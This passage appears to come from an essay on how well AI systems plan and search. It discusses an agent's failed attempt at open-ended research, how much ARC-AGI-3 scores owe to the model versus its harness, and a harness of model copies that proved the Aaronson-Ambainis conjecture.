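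Research is harder to judge than freelance work, because a researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether the current approach is worth continuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on a language model, and more money for running experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both.

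The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, and its initial ideas were close to the human authors'. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed direction after that. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper. It finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

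These were failures of search. The agent still had ideas, criticism and money, but it examined too few alternatives and stuck with poor ones. AlphaZero's search used a formula to return to neglected moves and a score to detect when a line was going badly, whereas an agent doing research has to supply both itself.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and companies have released stronger models since. A repeat of one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness gave much the same result.

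In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". The gap is well supported, but it is less clear that it is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people rather than programs judge the work, rose by almost 39 percentage points in about a year. However, freelance projects come with a brief and a professional's finished version for comparison, which makes success easier to recognise than it is in research. Showing that the gap is growing would require testing successive models on the same open-ended problems, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do regularly.

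### The network and the system around it

A sceptic could credit AlphaZero's planning to its search program rather than its neural network. For language models, the ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough comparison of how much the network and the setup around it contribute, because ARC Prize has tested different networks in a similar setup and the same network in different setups.

The network matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize may have changed some details between the two tests, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

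GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on the software used to run it. At the same reasoning effort, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when OpenAI's own software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. With this software, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so the improvement probably came from better memory of the game rather than longer deliberation. People wrote the software that provides this memory, but it contains no strategy for playing.

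Humanity's First Exam allowed no tools, so the answers came from the network and the reasoning it wrote out. That reasoning helped much more on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its chance of 16 right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images. It makes sense to credit the reasoning to the network, since the only outside help is a loop that feeds each token it produces back in.

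In other systems, people wrote more of the planning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entries in the 2025 ARC competition ran loops that proposed solutions, checked them and tried again. A more elaborate harness produced the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how the harness ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. Turturean chose the problem and built the harness.

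Nobody has published a test of how far a single copy of the model would have got, so the harness's contribution is unknown. But the harness had a different role from AlphaZero's search program. In Turturean's system, the model proposed the mathematical ideas and judged which were promising, while the harness let many copies work on them together.
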